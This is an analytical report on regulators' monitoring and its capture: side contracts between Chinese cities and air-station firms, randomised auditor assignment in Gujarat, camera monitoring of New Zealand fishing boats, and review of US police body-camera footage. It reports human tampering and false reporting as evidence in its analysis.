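Automated stations still need people to maintain and repair them, and city environmental bureaus were initially in charge of that work. In October 2015 the ministry put the work out to tender. Six private firms won, and during 2016 they took over maintenance of nearly all of the roughly 1,500 stations in the national network.

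The ministry designed the contracts to keep the monitoring firms independent of local governments. It divided the cities into twelve groups, most of them spread over several provinces, and gave each firm two groups. This would make it hard for a firm to grow close to any one local government. No firm ran the stations in its home city. The ministry also paid all the operating costs, so a city could not withhold fees from a strict firm. A reform in the Indian state of Gujarat similarly stopped factories from paying their auditors directly.

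Outsourcing did not keep local officials away from the equipment. A Wuhan firm was already maintaining the Chang'an station when officials there put cotton in it. The water spraying in late 2017 came more than a year after the handover.

The contracts also left cities free to hire the same firms for other work, though cities could not pay them for the monitoring itself. Local bureaus run their own additional stations in industrial zones and less urban areas, and they buy equipment and services for those stations from companies like these six.

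### Contracts with the city's own monitor

For *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) collected 431 contracts that local environmental bureaus gave to the six firms between 2015 and 2018. One of the six ran each city's stations, but a city could hire any of them. The paper compares how often cities hired the firm that ran their stations with how often they hired the other five, before and after the transfer.

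The main analysis covers the 128 city-firm pairs that signed at least one contract in those four years. In an average quarter of 2015, 12.5% of these pairs signed a contract. After the transfer, the quarterly chance of a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points more for a city and its own monitor than for the other pairs. The increase came abruptly in 2016 and had not clearly faded by the end of 2018.

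In a comparison of 291 cities, only 34 had signed contracts with their own monitor. Contracts more than doubled in both versions of the analysis, but from a very low national level. Across all pairings, including those that never did business, the increase was 1.2 percentage points from a base of 0.9%.

Fisman and colleagues tested whether ambition influenced the contracts by looking at the age of each city's party secretary, its most powerful official. Senior city officials retire at 60 and need at least three years left to serve when promoted. Promotions cluster around the National People's Congress, which met in March 2018. A secretary who was 57 then could still hope for promotion, while one who was 58 probably could not. If cities had hired monitors only for the quality of their work, this one-year difference should not have affected the contracts.

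The party secretary's age seems to have mattered a great deal. The increase in contracts was about 22 points larger where the secretary was 57 or younger, and close to zero where the secretary was older. This calculation leaves out Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing, whose secretaries retire at 65. When those four cities are included, the older group also gave more contracts to their monitors, so the result depends partly on the choice to exclude them, which is reasonable.

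### Lower readings under an unchanged sky

After a city signed its first contract with the firm monitoring its air, the stations' PM2.5 readings fell by about 5%, PM10 readings by about 4% and the overall air-quality index by about 3%. Satellite estimates for the air around the same stations did not change. The readings had not been falling before the contract, and the fall was larger when compared with cities that hired one of the other five firms in the same month. Which firm the city hired therefore seems to have mattered more than buying equipment.

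Enforcement also shifted away from plants near the stations. Plants within 15 kilometres of a station became 2.2 percentage points less likely to receive an air-pollution penalty in a given quarter, relative to plants 30 to 45 kilometres away. The average chance beforehand was 2.9%. Part of the gap came from extra penalties for the distant plants. Penalties for water, noise and other pollution did not shift in this way. Plants near the stations tend to be larger and to emit more, so lower readings may have let cities be more lenient with the factories that mattered most to the economy and air quality.

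Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65–130% of any improvement from the outsourcing reform in cities with these contracts. This is the least secure number in the study. Among the more polluted half of cities, satellite estimates of PM2.5 improved by 0.56 micrograms less between late 2015 and late 2018 in cities that had hired their monitor. They compared that shortfall with an earlier estimate by the economists Axbard and Deng, who found that real-time monitoring had reduced PM2.5 by 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms. Dividing 0.56 by those two figures gives roughly the published range. But Axbard and Deng studied the introduction of automated monitoring, which is a different reform from the transfer to private firms. In the less polluted half of cities, the contracts had no detectable effect on actual air quality.

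### Rival explanations

The study contains no direct evidence that a city and a firm struck a bargain, or that anyone altered a reading in return for a contract. Fisman and colleagues suspect water spraying, because the stations send their data automatically. They offer one indirect test. Rain washes particles out of the air and lowers the readings, but this effect weakened after a city hired its monitor, as it would if someone were already spraying water.

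Cities also chose whether to sign, and those that did were larger and more polluted. A firm could win such contracts innocently because local officials knew it from its work on the stations, but that would not explain why station readings and satellite estimates diverged afterwards. Compatible equipment is an unlikely reason for the contracts, because in the one ministry contract that Fisman and colleagues could examine, none of the approved equipment came from the six firms.

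The satellite comparison could easily miss a genuine clean-up close to the stations, because its main dataset divides the world into cells about 50 kilometres across. Yang and colleagues found cities doing this kind of local clean-up. However, a finer satellite measure covering the air within 5 kilometres of each station also stayed flat. Penalties for nearby factories fell relative to those for distant ones, the opposite of what a local clean-up would require. Collusion therefore remains the best explanation, although the evidence for it is circumstantial.

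If it is right, the contracts are the side payment in Tirole's model but look like ordinary business. The ministry had guarded against long acquaintance and direct payment, but cities with a strong enough motive created a new tie within months.

### What the mandate achieved

Despite these evasions, the public and the ministry had far better information than before. A 5% understatement in a few dozen cities is much smaller than the average gap that automation exposed. Residents also used the new information. Online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled when a city's stations went online, and searches for air filters rose by 17–20%, although publicity around the new system may account for some of these increases.

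The air has also become much cleaner. In 2013 the average PM2.5 concentration was 72 micrograms, and only three of the 74 cities with real-time data met the national standard, according to Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The environment ministry's average for 2025, which covers many more cities, was 28.0, according to GMT8 Press' *National environmental air quality reaches historical peak in 2025* (2026). If Axbard and Deng's estimate is right, monitoring directly accounts for less than one microgram of the improvement. The government also restricted coal, steel and cement production and spent heavily on pollution controls. But it could hardly have directed such a campaign using the readings that cities submitted before 2013.

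More city leaders now have a reason to want lower pollution readings. In March 2026 the government tightened the annual PM2.5 standard from 35 to 30 micrograms per cubic metre, and within a month the number of provincial capitals in breach rose from six to 18, according to Zhang and Qin (2026).

The rules on falsification have become stricter too. The State Council's *生态环境监测条例* (2025) (Regulation on Ecological and Environmental Monitoring), in force since January 2026, forbids officials to falsify public monitoring data or to hint that others should. The bureau director in Chang'an had argued in court that he merely acquiesced in the tampering. Anyone who interferes with a station faces a fine of 20,000 to 200,000 yuan, and a monitoring firm that falsifies data can be fined up to 2 million yuan and banned from the industry.

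The regulation also bars monitoring firms from accepting commissions that may create a conflict of interest. This could cover the side contracts, but the text does not define a conflict or mention cities that hire the operator of their own stations. A firm that breaks the rule faces a fine of at most 200,000 yuan and confiscation of illegal gains. In quarters when a city hired one of the firms, the contracts in Fisman and colleagues' data totaled about 5 million yuan on average, although a few very large ones raise that figure. Fisman and colleagues suggest that firms might not bid to run the stations if a stricter ban shut operators out of local business.

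Private testing firms still get caught inventing data. In April 2026, inspectors found that a Shenzhen company had given moisture figures in three reports without taking samples, according to a correction order from the Shenzhen Ecology and Environment Bureau (*责令改正违法行为决定书*, 2026).

The ministry itself now relies more on satellites. Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026) reports that on-site inspections fell by nearly 40% in 2025 while the rate at which authorities detected problems rose. Officials credit this change to satellites, AI and data analysis. *Plan to Improve Eco-environmental Monitoring* (Gong, 2026) describes a national plan for 2026–2030 to improve a network that combines monitoring from space, air, ground and sea. City officials cannot physically interfere with satellites, so this should make crude tampering, such as stuffing cotton into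 ground monitors, harder to hide from Beijing.

Outsiders may find it harder to check the results. The 2026 regulation makes the national and provincial environment departments responsible for publishing air-quality readings and forbids anyone to publish them unlawfully. Foreign satellite data remain available, but the procurement records that exposed the side contracts are harder to get. In 2024 the finance ministry's database began showing the public only the most recent three years of contracts. Fisman and colleagues had downloaded their records before the change.

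## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Many factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, must have an outside firm measure their pollution every year. Until 2015, each factory chose and paid that firm, and the state regulator barely used the reports because it did not believe them. A trial on several hundred factories showed that the same auditors became much more honest when someone else chose, paid and checked them.

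### A market for clean reports

The Gujarat High Court created the audits in 1996 because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants. An auditor visited three times a year to sample wastewater and chimney gases. A plant that did not submit a report risked being closed and losing its water and electricity.

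The court foresaw a conflict of interest and added safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify anyone who filed false reports. But plants still hired their own auditors and could choose among them.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants in Gujarat paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so an auditor who took every sample would have lost about 16,000 rupees on the job. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements and made up the figures.

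A plant that gets a bad report can hire a different auditor the next year, and a reputation for leniency attracts other plants. A strict auditor gains nothing unless the board checks the readings, which it seldom did. The auditor is in the same position as the engineer in Tirole's workshop, except that the side payment is the next contract.

The board assumed that the reports were wrong and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Dye manufacturers then asked the High Court to scrap the audits, partly because the board was not acting on them. The court dismissed the case in 2010 and ordered the board to use the reports, saying the data should not "collect dust in the archives of its office", according to TaxGuru, an Indian legal news site.

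### The trial

The board had already asked researchers for help in 2009, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network. Their trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, came under new audit rules for 2009 and 2010. The rest kept hiring their own auditors.

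Under the new rules, each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. A false reading therefore had an 80% chance of not being rechecked. If readings were selected independently, the chance that none of ten false readings would be rechecked was 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

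In the first year, inaccurate auditors faced no stated penalty. In the second year, all auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors did not know that anyone would check, and the board never saw the results. The researchers could then compare the readings auditors reported with the colleges' readings at the same outlets, under both sets of rules.

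### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for dust in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Where plants hired their own auditors, 73% of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it.

The auditors also missed some very clean plants, probably because it was cheaper to write down a figure just inside the limit than to measure and document a very low one. Reports of narrow compliance may also have attracted less attention than reports of very low pollution.

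False reporting by auditors seems to explain the gap better than temporary clean-ups do. Plants knew when their auditor was coming and could have switched on their pollution controls for the day. But plants under the new rules had the same notice, and their auditors' readings were much closer to the colleges'. A temporary clean-up would also not explain the missing low readings.

Across all the pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditors still shaded some readings under the new rules, since 39% of their dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same plants.

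Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers assigned them than when a plant hired them. Because the same firms reported differently under each system, better auditors joining the trial can't explain the result.

### Fewer extreme polluters

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not the plant had submitted a report. Emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was small and not statistically significant. J-PAL's case study reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which makes the result sound broader than it was.

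The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They believed the extreme readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also bad.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The plants that cleaned up had the highest pollution, and the board's penalties explain why. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit. In the inequality from the first section, honest auditors raised q for every plant, but L was large only for the worst polluters.

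About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit report in a typical year. Some had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them, and others chose to risk the penalty, which was severe on paper. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among those that didn't report, which would mean the board lacked reports from some of the plants it most needed to know about, despite the mandate.

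### Which parts of the package mattered

The trial tested the new rules as a package, because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. Its results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee or the repeat checks.

The evidence on the bonus is better. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The most likely explanation is that auditors became stricter once they could earn more for accuracy. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so this is a before-and-after comparison, and another change that season could explain the jump.

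Repeat checks alone may also have made reports more accurate. Auditors working for plants outside the new rules reported more accurately if the colleges had recently rechecked another of their clients in that group. This evidence is tentative, but it fits the idea that auditors had assumed nobody was checking their reports.

A higher fee alone would probably have achieved little, since an unchecked auditor could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. The other measures also seem to depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, being lenient will still win auditors business, even when the regulator checks a sample of readings. If the regulator assigns auditors but lets the fee fall below the cost of sampling, auditors will skimp on sampling again. Together, the measures raise the bribe a plant would have to offer, because the auditor could lose both a bonus and a place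 in the scheme.

This is close to the remedy Tirole left open for a principal who can later see some sign of true quality. The colleges supplied that sign, so the regulator had to trust them. Duflo and colleagues warned that the people doing the repeat checks might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer than two years.

They estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

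### What survived after 2015

The board's leaders approved a revised audit scheme in 2012 but did not introduce it until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the trial. The scheme called for random assignment of auditors, a preset fee and repeat checks by academic auditors. From March 2015, software assigned the auditors, so neither plants nor officials could choose them. Random assignment was still the practice five years later, when the board announced that it would allot auditors for 2020–21 "through randomization", according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

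The revised scheme differed from the trial. J-PAL's case study describes a fixed fee paid by the plants and does not mention a bonus for accuracy. Losing the bonus could matter, because reported pollution rose sharply when the trial introduced it. A plant that pays a fixed fee to an auditor it cannot choose has much less influence over the auditor than before, though it may still be able to offer a bribe.

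Later evidence on audit quality is discouraging. *Other important issues*, a chapter in the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 review of air-pollution control in Gujarat, covers audit reports from 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. Only six reports estimated a unit's total pollution, and five of those estimates were wrong. Some chimney readings in the reports did not match readings from the board's inspections or the plants' continuous sensors. The board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors, and the public could not see the reports.

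This suggests that the board kept assigning auditors at random but paid little attention to their reports. It does not prove that auditors had gone back to shading their reports. The review covered a small selection of units, including power stations and refineries, while the trial had covered small and medium-sized plants. The review also does not give the size or direction of the mismatches, and pollution varies from day to day.

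The board may not have had the staff to do more. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of permits the board oversaw under the main pollution laws more than tripled, from 9,251 to 30,964, while the number of samples it analysed rose by only a quarter. The state government told the national auditors that it would consider publishing the reports.

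### More inspections, little more compliance

More staff would not necessarily have solved the problem. Alongside the audit trial, the same economists tested extra inspections by the board in a sample of 960 plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the inspection rate, with the extra visits assigned at random, increased compliance only slightly.

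Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that plants in the group assigned extra inspections were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited. But the board was no more likely to find the plants it was prepared to punish severely, which were those emitting more than five times the limit.

When the board chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it suspected. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while the plants it expected to pollute most might receive ten. Using a model based on the trial, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the board's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Spreading visits evenly would have wasted much of what the board knew, though it would have looked fairer and been harder for a corrupt official to manipulate.

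The board still knew too little about which plants polluted most, and according to the model, better monitoring would cut emissions. This helps explain why honest audits achieved more than extra inspections. The board had shown that it would act against extreme polluters, and it could use accurate audits to identify them. Random assignment also kept plants from picking a friendly auditor in the audit trial, whereas in the inspection trial it kept the board from picking likely offenders.

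The board has since also tried charging for pollution below the extreme levels. In Surat, continuous sensors now supply data to an emissions-trading market, in which plants need permits for the dust they emit. Moderate polluters therefore gain from each reduction, even if the board would never have cut off their electricity. J-PAL reports that plants in the market cut their emissions by 20 to 30% relative to plants under the old rules.

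### Random assignment elsewhere

Italy provides stronger evidence that how auditors are assigned matters on its own, apart from the other changes made in Gujarat. Mayors there used to appoint the auditors who checked their own towns' budgets. A 2011 reform replaced this with random assignment, but each town switched only when its current auditor's term expired, so researchers could compare towns that switched early with towns still waiting.

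Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that random assignment broke the connections between mayors and auditors, and that towns then ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt. The gains were greatest where the risk of capture had been highest. They were also greater where the auditors had more expertise, so a regulator that assigns auditors at random still needs competent ones. However, better budgets are only indirect evidence that audits became more truthful.

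India's Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) adopted a design closer to the Gujarat trial for plants in its middle pollution category. The board picks auditors at random and pays them itself, while plants pay the board a fixed fee. Plants that submit an audit are exempt from routine inspections. This saves the board work but removes one source of readings it could use to check the auditors.

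India's national rules are less clear about who chooses the auditor. One of the Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) requires random assignment, but another lets auditors take assignments from the company behind a project. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) explains that industries can hire auditors to check their own compliance. If a company could use such an audit in place of a randomly assigned one, the old conflict of interest would return.

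The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. They bar auditors from having other contracts with the company they audit, the kind of tie Chinese cities formed with their air monitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends similar limits for auditors of AI companies. Gujarat's auditors must keep information about a project confidential, so residents near a plant may learn little from its audit. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. This rule may correct bad audits, but it could also let a captured official overrule an honest auditor.

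In March 2026, the ministry chose the National Productivity Council, a government body, to run the system. In a notice dated 26 May, the council told prospective auditors that application forms would be available soon.

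## Cameras on New Zealand fishing boats

Commercial fishing boats in New Zealand have to report what they catch, including dolphins and seabirds caught in their nets or on their hooks. For decades, most skippers did this with nobody on board to check. In August 2023 the government began requiring cameras on inshore boats, with about 250 boats covered by the end of the rollout, and reports of dolphins, albatrosses and discarded fish rose sharply. The cameras monitor private firms on behalf of Fisheries New Zealand, the part of the Ministry for Primary Industries that manages fishing. Fisheries New Zealand also holds the footage, and since 2025 the main dispute has been over whether the public can ask to see it.

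### Why skippers left animals out

Fishers could lose money by keeping an honest log. When boats catch protected animals, the government's responses range from educating fishers to closing fishing grounds, so a skipper who reports a dolphin may make a closure more likely for every boat in the area. Reporting fish can also cost money, because New Zealand limits catches through quotas and charges fishers who exceed their entitlement. For some species, dead fish returned to the sea count towards that entitlement, so a skipper who leaves them out of the log can catch more. Other omissions were probably careless, since a busy crew gains nothing by recording porcupine fish it is about to throw back.

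Government observers were the main check, and they sailed on few trips. On surface longliners, which catch tuna on long lines of baited hooks, observers watched 13% of hooks in 2018 and 3% in 2023, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Annual Report to the Commission Part 1* (2026), written for an international tuna body. In 2018 the observers recorded 0.336 seabirds per thousand hooks, while skippers across the whole fleet reported 0.067, a fifth of that rate. Observers may have sailed where birds were more common, so the gap is not an exact measure of under-reporting. But officials distrusted skippers' reports enough that scientists seldom used them for figures on discards and protected species, according to Bolger's *Overview of the rollout of on-board cameras on commercial fishing vessels* (2024), a Fisheries New Zealand briefing to its minister.

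### Objections and delays

Fishers and quota owners objected to the cost, the loss of privacy and the exposure of trade secrets. The government set aside NZ$68 million for the rollout and owns the equipment, but Bolger forecast running costs of about $15 million a year afterwards, of which the industry might have to pay $10.5 million. Quota owners would pay this share through levies, and fishers feared the owners would pass the cost on to them. Many crews live on their boats for months, so the cameras are in their homes as well as their workplaces. Footage could show rivals where a boat fishes and how it sets up its gear. The industry also worried that footage of even lawful fishing could damage its image.

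Cabinet agreed to cameras in April 2017 and planned to start in October 2018, but it kept postponing the start. New Zealand First, a party that has been in several coalition governments, had long opposed cameras, though it is unclear how much of the delay it caused. A trial began in November 2019 on boats off the west coast of the North Island, where fishing threatened the rare Māui dolphin. In 2020 ministers planned to have cameras on about 345 boats by 2024, according to Scoop's *Cameras Rolled Out Further Across Fishing Fleet*. The next delay came when the telecoms company Spark could not get its system working in time for a start in late 2022.

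The wider rollout began on 1 August 2023 with the boats that posed the greatest risk to protected species. Surface longliners followed in January 2024, and the last groups had to comply by 28 May 2025, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *On-board cameras for commercial fishing vessels*. By then the programme had shrunk, mainly because some owners had given up the fishing methods that required a camera. For example, some boats that fished with both lobster pots and set nets stopped using the nets. Giving up the nets avoids the monitoring, but it may also protect dolphins.

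The mandate covers boats that take about 85% of the inshore finfish catch. It leaves out the deepwater fleet, which takes about three quarters of the country's total wild catch. WWF-New Zealand's *Demand more cameras on fishing boats* objects to this gap.

### Checking the log against the footage

Each boat has two to four cameras aimed at the areas where the crew hauls, sorts and discards fish. The owner approves the camera positions, and the crew turns a switch to "active" before fishing and can turn it to "standby" afterwards, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *The on-board camera system*. A server on the boat encrypts the footage and uploads it over the mobile network once the boat is in range. Software then matches the footage to the electronic log the skipper files daily.

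Reviewers watch only a sample of the footage. Fisheries New Zealand picks fishing events at random, counting each time a boat sets and retrieves its gear as one event, and picks more in fisheries where protected species are at greater risk. Reviewers record what they see, and the agency compares their record with the log. By February 2024 they had reviewed about 30% of almost 6,500 events and referred 41 to compliance staff. Seafood New Zealand's *The value add of cameras*, a favourable account from the main industry body, gives a similar review rate of about 27% for the year to June 2025. Officials also budgeted $5 million for research into AI, partly to reduce how much footage they have to send, store and process.

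Sampling deters omissions the way the repeat checks on auditors in Gujarat do, because skippers file their logs without knowing which events the agency will review. If reviewers check 30% of events, a skipper who leaves a dolphin out of the log for ten events has about a 3% chance that none of them will be reviewed.

The agency can also use the sample to estimate how complete the logs are. In 2025 fishers reported 97% of the protected-species captures that reviewers found. Since the footage is chosen at random, the logs for unreviewed events are probably about as complete. But the estimate covers only captures that the cameras can show. A bird that falls off the hook before it reaches the boat may be missing from both the log and the footage, and so may anything that happens while a camera is off. Cameras monitored 92% of the surface longline fleet's hooks in 2025. The ministry attributes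 the gap to intermittent technical and operational problems, though a skipper who wanted to hide misconduct would also have a reason to turn the camera off.

A camera may improve reporting even if nobody watches the footage. *Protected species capture interactions* (2023) compared ways of counting the black petrels that longliners catch. When a boat had a camera, the skipper's reports roughly matched the estimated number of captures, even if nobody had assessed the video. On boats with neither a camera nor an observer, skippers reported fewer captures than estimated, although the estimates seemed too high.

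One crew was fined for not reporting a Hector's dolphin that reviewers saw on video, according to *Fisheries New Zealand reports second highest levels of Hector’s dolphin bycatch*.

### The jump in reports

Fisheries New Zealand compared what boats reported once their cameras were running with what they had reported from 2018 until then. It published two sets of results in early 2024. The earlier figures come from Bolger, and the later ones from Newsroom's *Govt urged to protect seabirds on the brink of extinction* (2024) and RNZ (2024).

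| What skippers reported | February 2024 | 1 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin captures | 2.5 times the earlier level | 6.8 times |
| Albatross interactions | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| Volume of fish discarded | up 30% | up 46% |
| Number of fish species in the catch | up 25% | up 34% |

By April 2025, with more boats in the programme, reported dolphin captures were 6.1 times the earlier level. Reports rose when the cameras arrived and stayed at the new level, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*.

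Some of the largest increases started from almost nothing. Set-net boats reported 250 times as much discarded snapper as before, but that was only 1.3 kilograms per event, up from about five grams.

Greenpeace's *Cameras reveal mass underreporting of dolphin, albatross and fish bycatch* treats the figures as proof that the industry hid its captures for decades. Seafood New Zealand's chief executive, Jeremy Helson, told RNZ that fishers may be reporting more carefully now that cameras are on board. Both explanations imply that the old logs were incomplete, but they differ mainly over whether skippers meant to mislead.

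### More reports, not necessarily more captures

The conservation group Forest & Bird said the 2025 figures did not mean boats were catching more animals than before. A skipper who catches four dolphins a year but reports only one will appear to have quadrupled his captures if he starts reporting them all. An earlier camera trial supports this reading. Reported seabird captures rose from 0.0044 to 0.0089 per thousand hooks on participating snapper longliners, according to *Onboard cameras double the rate of seabird bycatch*, published by ACAP, an international body that protects albatrosses and petrels.

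The official multiples are still a poor measure of how much skippers used to hide. Dolphin captures are rare, so a few more can change the multiple a lot, which is probably why it went from 2.5 to 6.8 in two months. Fisheries New Zealand recorded 15 captures of Hector's dolphins in 2024 and eight in 2025. The albatross figure counts "interactions", which include birds that touched the gear and left unharmed, so it doesn't measure deaths. The multiples also compare the first six to eight months of camera footage with several full years before it, and captures may vary with the season.

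The apparent effect of cameras also depends on the baseline. Surface longliners reported 0.067 seabirds per thousand hooks in 2018, 0.175 in 2023, and 0.201 in 2024, when cameras became compulsory for them. The 2024 rate is about twice the 2018–2023 average but only 15% higher than the 2023 rate. Skippers may have started reporting more carefully because they knew cameras were coming, or electronic logs may have made reporting easier. Either way, using the whole 2018–2023 period as the baseline attributes to cameras changes that happened before they were compulsory.

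In 2025 the rate fell to 0.123. Longliners may really have caught fewer birds, because since October 2024 they have had to use either hook-shielding devices or a combination of three other measures to keep birds off their hooks. But the ministry warns that comparisons with earlier years are "not straightforward" because the monitoring changed.

Despite the 97% match, skippers with cameras still reported fewer seabirds per thousand hooks in 2024 than observers had recorded in five of the previous six years. The observers may have been on riskier trips, or both the skippers and the cameras may be missing birds. Putting observers on boats with cameras could help explain the gap, but Fisheries New Zealand has greatly reduced observer coverage of the inshore and tuna fleets as cameras have replaced observers.

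### Who may see the footage

Fisheries New Zealand controls the footage from fishing boats, much as police forces often control footage from officers' body cameras. Anyone can request it under the Official Information Act, but the agency can withhold it to protect privacy, commercial interests or an investigation. The agency usually offers a written summary, and it may release still photographs or let the person watch the footage in its office.

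Shane Jones of New Zealand First, who became fisheries minister in 2023, wanted to end requests for the footage under the Official Information Act. By February 2024 he had asked officials about a law that keeps livestock-tracing data outside the Act. A year later he opened a consultation on whether to keep the existing rules or exempt the footage. He favoured the exemption because it would keep footage from people campaigning against the industry, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Cutting fishing footage from OIA reach mooted*. The NZ Herald reported that he also acknowledged his coalition partners, the National and ACT parties, considered the cameras permanent.

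The government chose the exemption in August 2025. Fisheries New Zealand's *Summary of Fisheries Act reforms* (2025) lists it with other "camera programme improvements". WWF-New Zealand's *Fisheries ‘reforms’ a further blow* objects that the reforms would also limit the scope of the cameras.

The Fisheries Amendment Bill followed in March 2026. It would permanently exempt footage from the Official Information Act and let the ministry share it only in limited circumstances, mainly for law enforcement or with the boat's owner or operator. Anyone who broke the conditions attached to shared footage could be fined up to $50,000. The bill would also give operators a reason to want monitoring, since they could return some quota fish to the sea if the boat was monitored by a camera or observer.

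A serious argument for secrecy is that skippers may be less candid if a truthful report of a dead dolphin leads to a public video of it. Reviewers cannot watch all the footage, so the ministry still depends on honest logs. The Chief Ombudsman, John Allen, who reviews refusals to release official information, accepted that this was a legitimate concern. But he told Parliament in *Ombudsman’s comments on Fisheries Amendment Bill* (2026) that existing law already dealt with it. His office had received only a handful of complaints about footage and had never needed to recommend releasing a recording in full. Cabinet could also have such a recommendation overridden.

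Allen also pointed out that the footage is evidence about the ministry's own conduct. Without a right to request it, the public could not check whether an official summary matched what happened on deck, or whether officials had ignored a serious breach. He suggested dropping the exemption and, if fishers needed more assurance, making the conditions on released footage enforceable. His proposal seems better than the bill's exemption because it addresses the fear of misuse and still lets outsiders check the ministry's decisions.

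*Why fisheries policy is such a hot issue this election* (MacManus, 2026) reports that Jones had once chaired Sealord, the country's largest fishing company, and that his party had received large donations from fishing businesses. These ties could be a form of capture, although the party had long opposed cameras and companies often donate to politicians who already agree with them.

Recreational fishers did the most to stop the bill. National and Act withdrew their support, and in June 2026 Jones told the select committee that the bill was on hold. The fishers were angry mainly about the bill's effect on fish stocks, including a plan to let commercial boats sell undersized snapper, so its suspension is weak evidence that voters cared about access to footage. New Zealand First has not abandoned the bill. The election that followed the suspension produced no majority, and *Wtf is going on and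 other burning post-election questions, answered* (Neville, 2026) reports that the parties were still negotiating on 4 December. Footage was still subject to the Official Information Act on that date.

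## Police body cameras and the software that reviews them

Many American police officers wear cameras that record their dealings with the public. A police department usually stores its own footage and decides who sees it, whereas New Zealand's fishing boats send theirs to a regulator. Departments bought cameras fairly readily, but they watch very little of the footage. Software can now search all of it for misconduct, but police in Vallejo, Seattle and Aurora each stopped using such software within about two years.

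### Why police forces bought cameras

The first American camera programme began in 2012, and early reports of steep falls in complaints and use of force encouraged other departments to follow, according to R Street Institute's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras*. In an early trial in Rialto, a Californian city with 115 officers, police used force significantly less on shifts with cameras, but complaints did not differ significantly, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website. After a policeman killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, the Obama administration announced $75 million to help equip up to 50,000 officers with cameras.

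Police also expected the footage to help them. It often supported officers' testimony in court, and many officials still believe cameras clear officers more often than they incriminate them. In terms of the first section's inequality, a department that believes this expects a low q, a high V and a federal grant to cover much of the cost.

Washington, D.C., then ran a much larger trial, assigning cameras at random among more than 2,000 officers. The city hoped cameras would improve officers' behaviour and make them more accountable, according to The Lab @ DC's *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Metropolitan Police Department Body-Worn Camera Program*. The results, published in 2017, showed no significant difference in use of force or complaints between officers with cameras and those without.

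One possible explanation is that officers did not expect anyone to watch. Researchers who later ran a trial in Arizona call this the "footage review problem" in *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*. In Castle Shannon, a Pennsylvania town with 14 officers, the required spot checks cover only about 1% of stored footage, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?*

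If an officer insults someone in ten recordings and the department reviews a random 1% of its recordings, there is a 90% chance that nobody will watch any of the ten. Police do look at footage after a shooting or a serious complaint, so cameras are mainly a risk to officers whose misconduct has already attracted attention.

### Cameras for immigration agents

Two federal agencies were much slower to adopt cameras: US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol. No federal law requires their agents to wear cameras.

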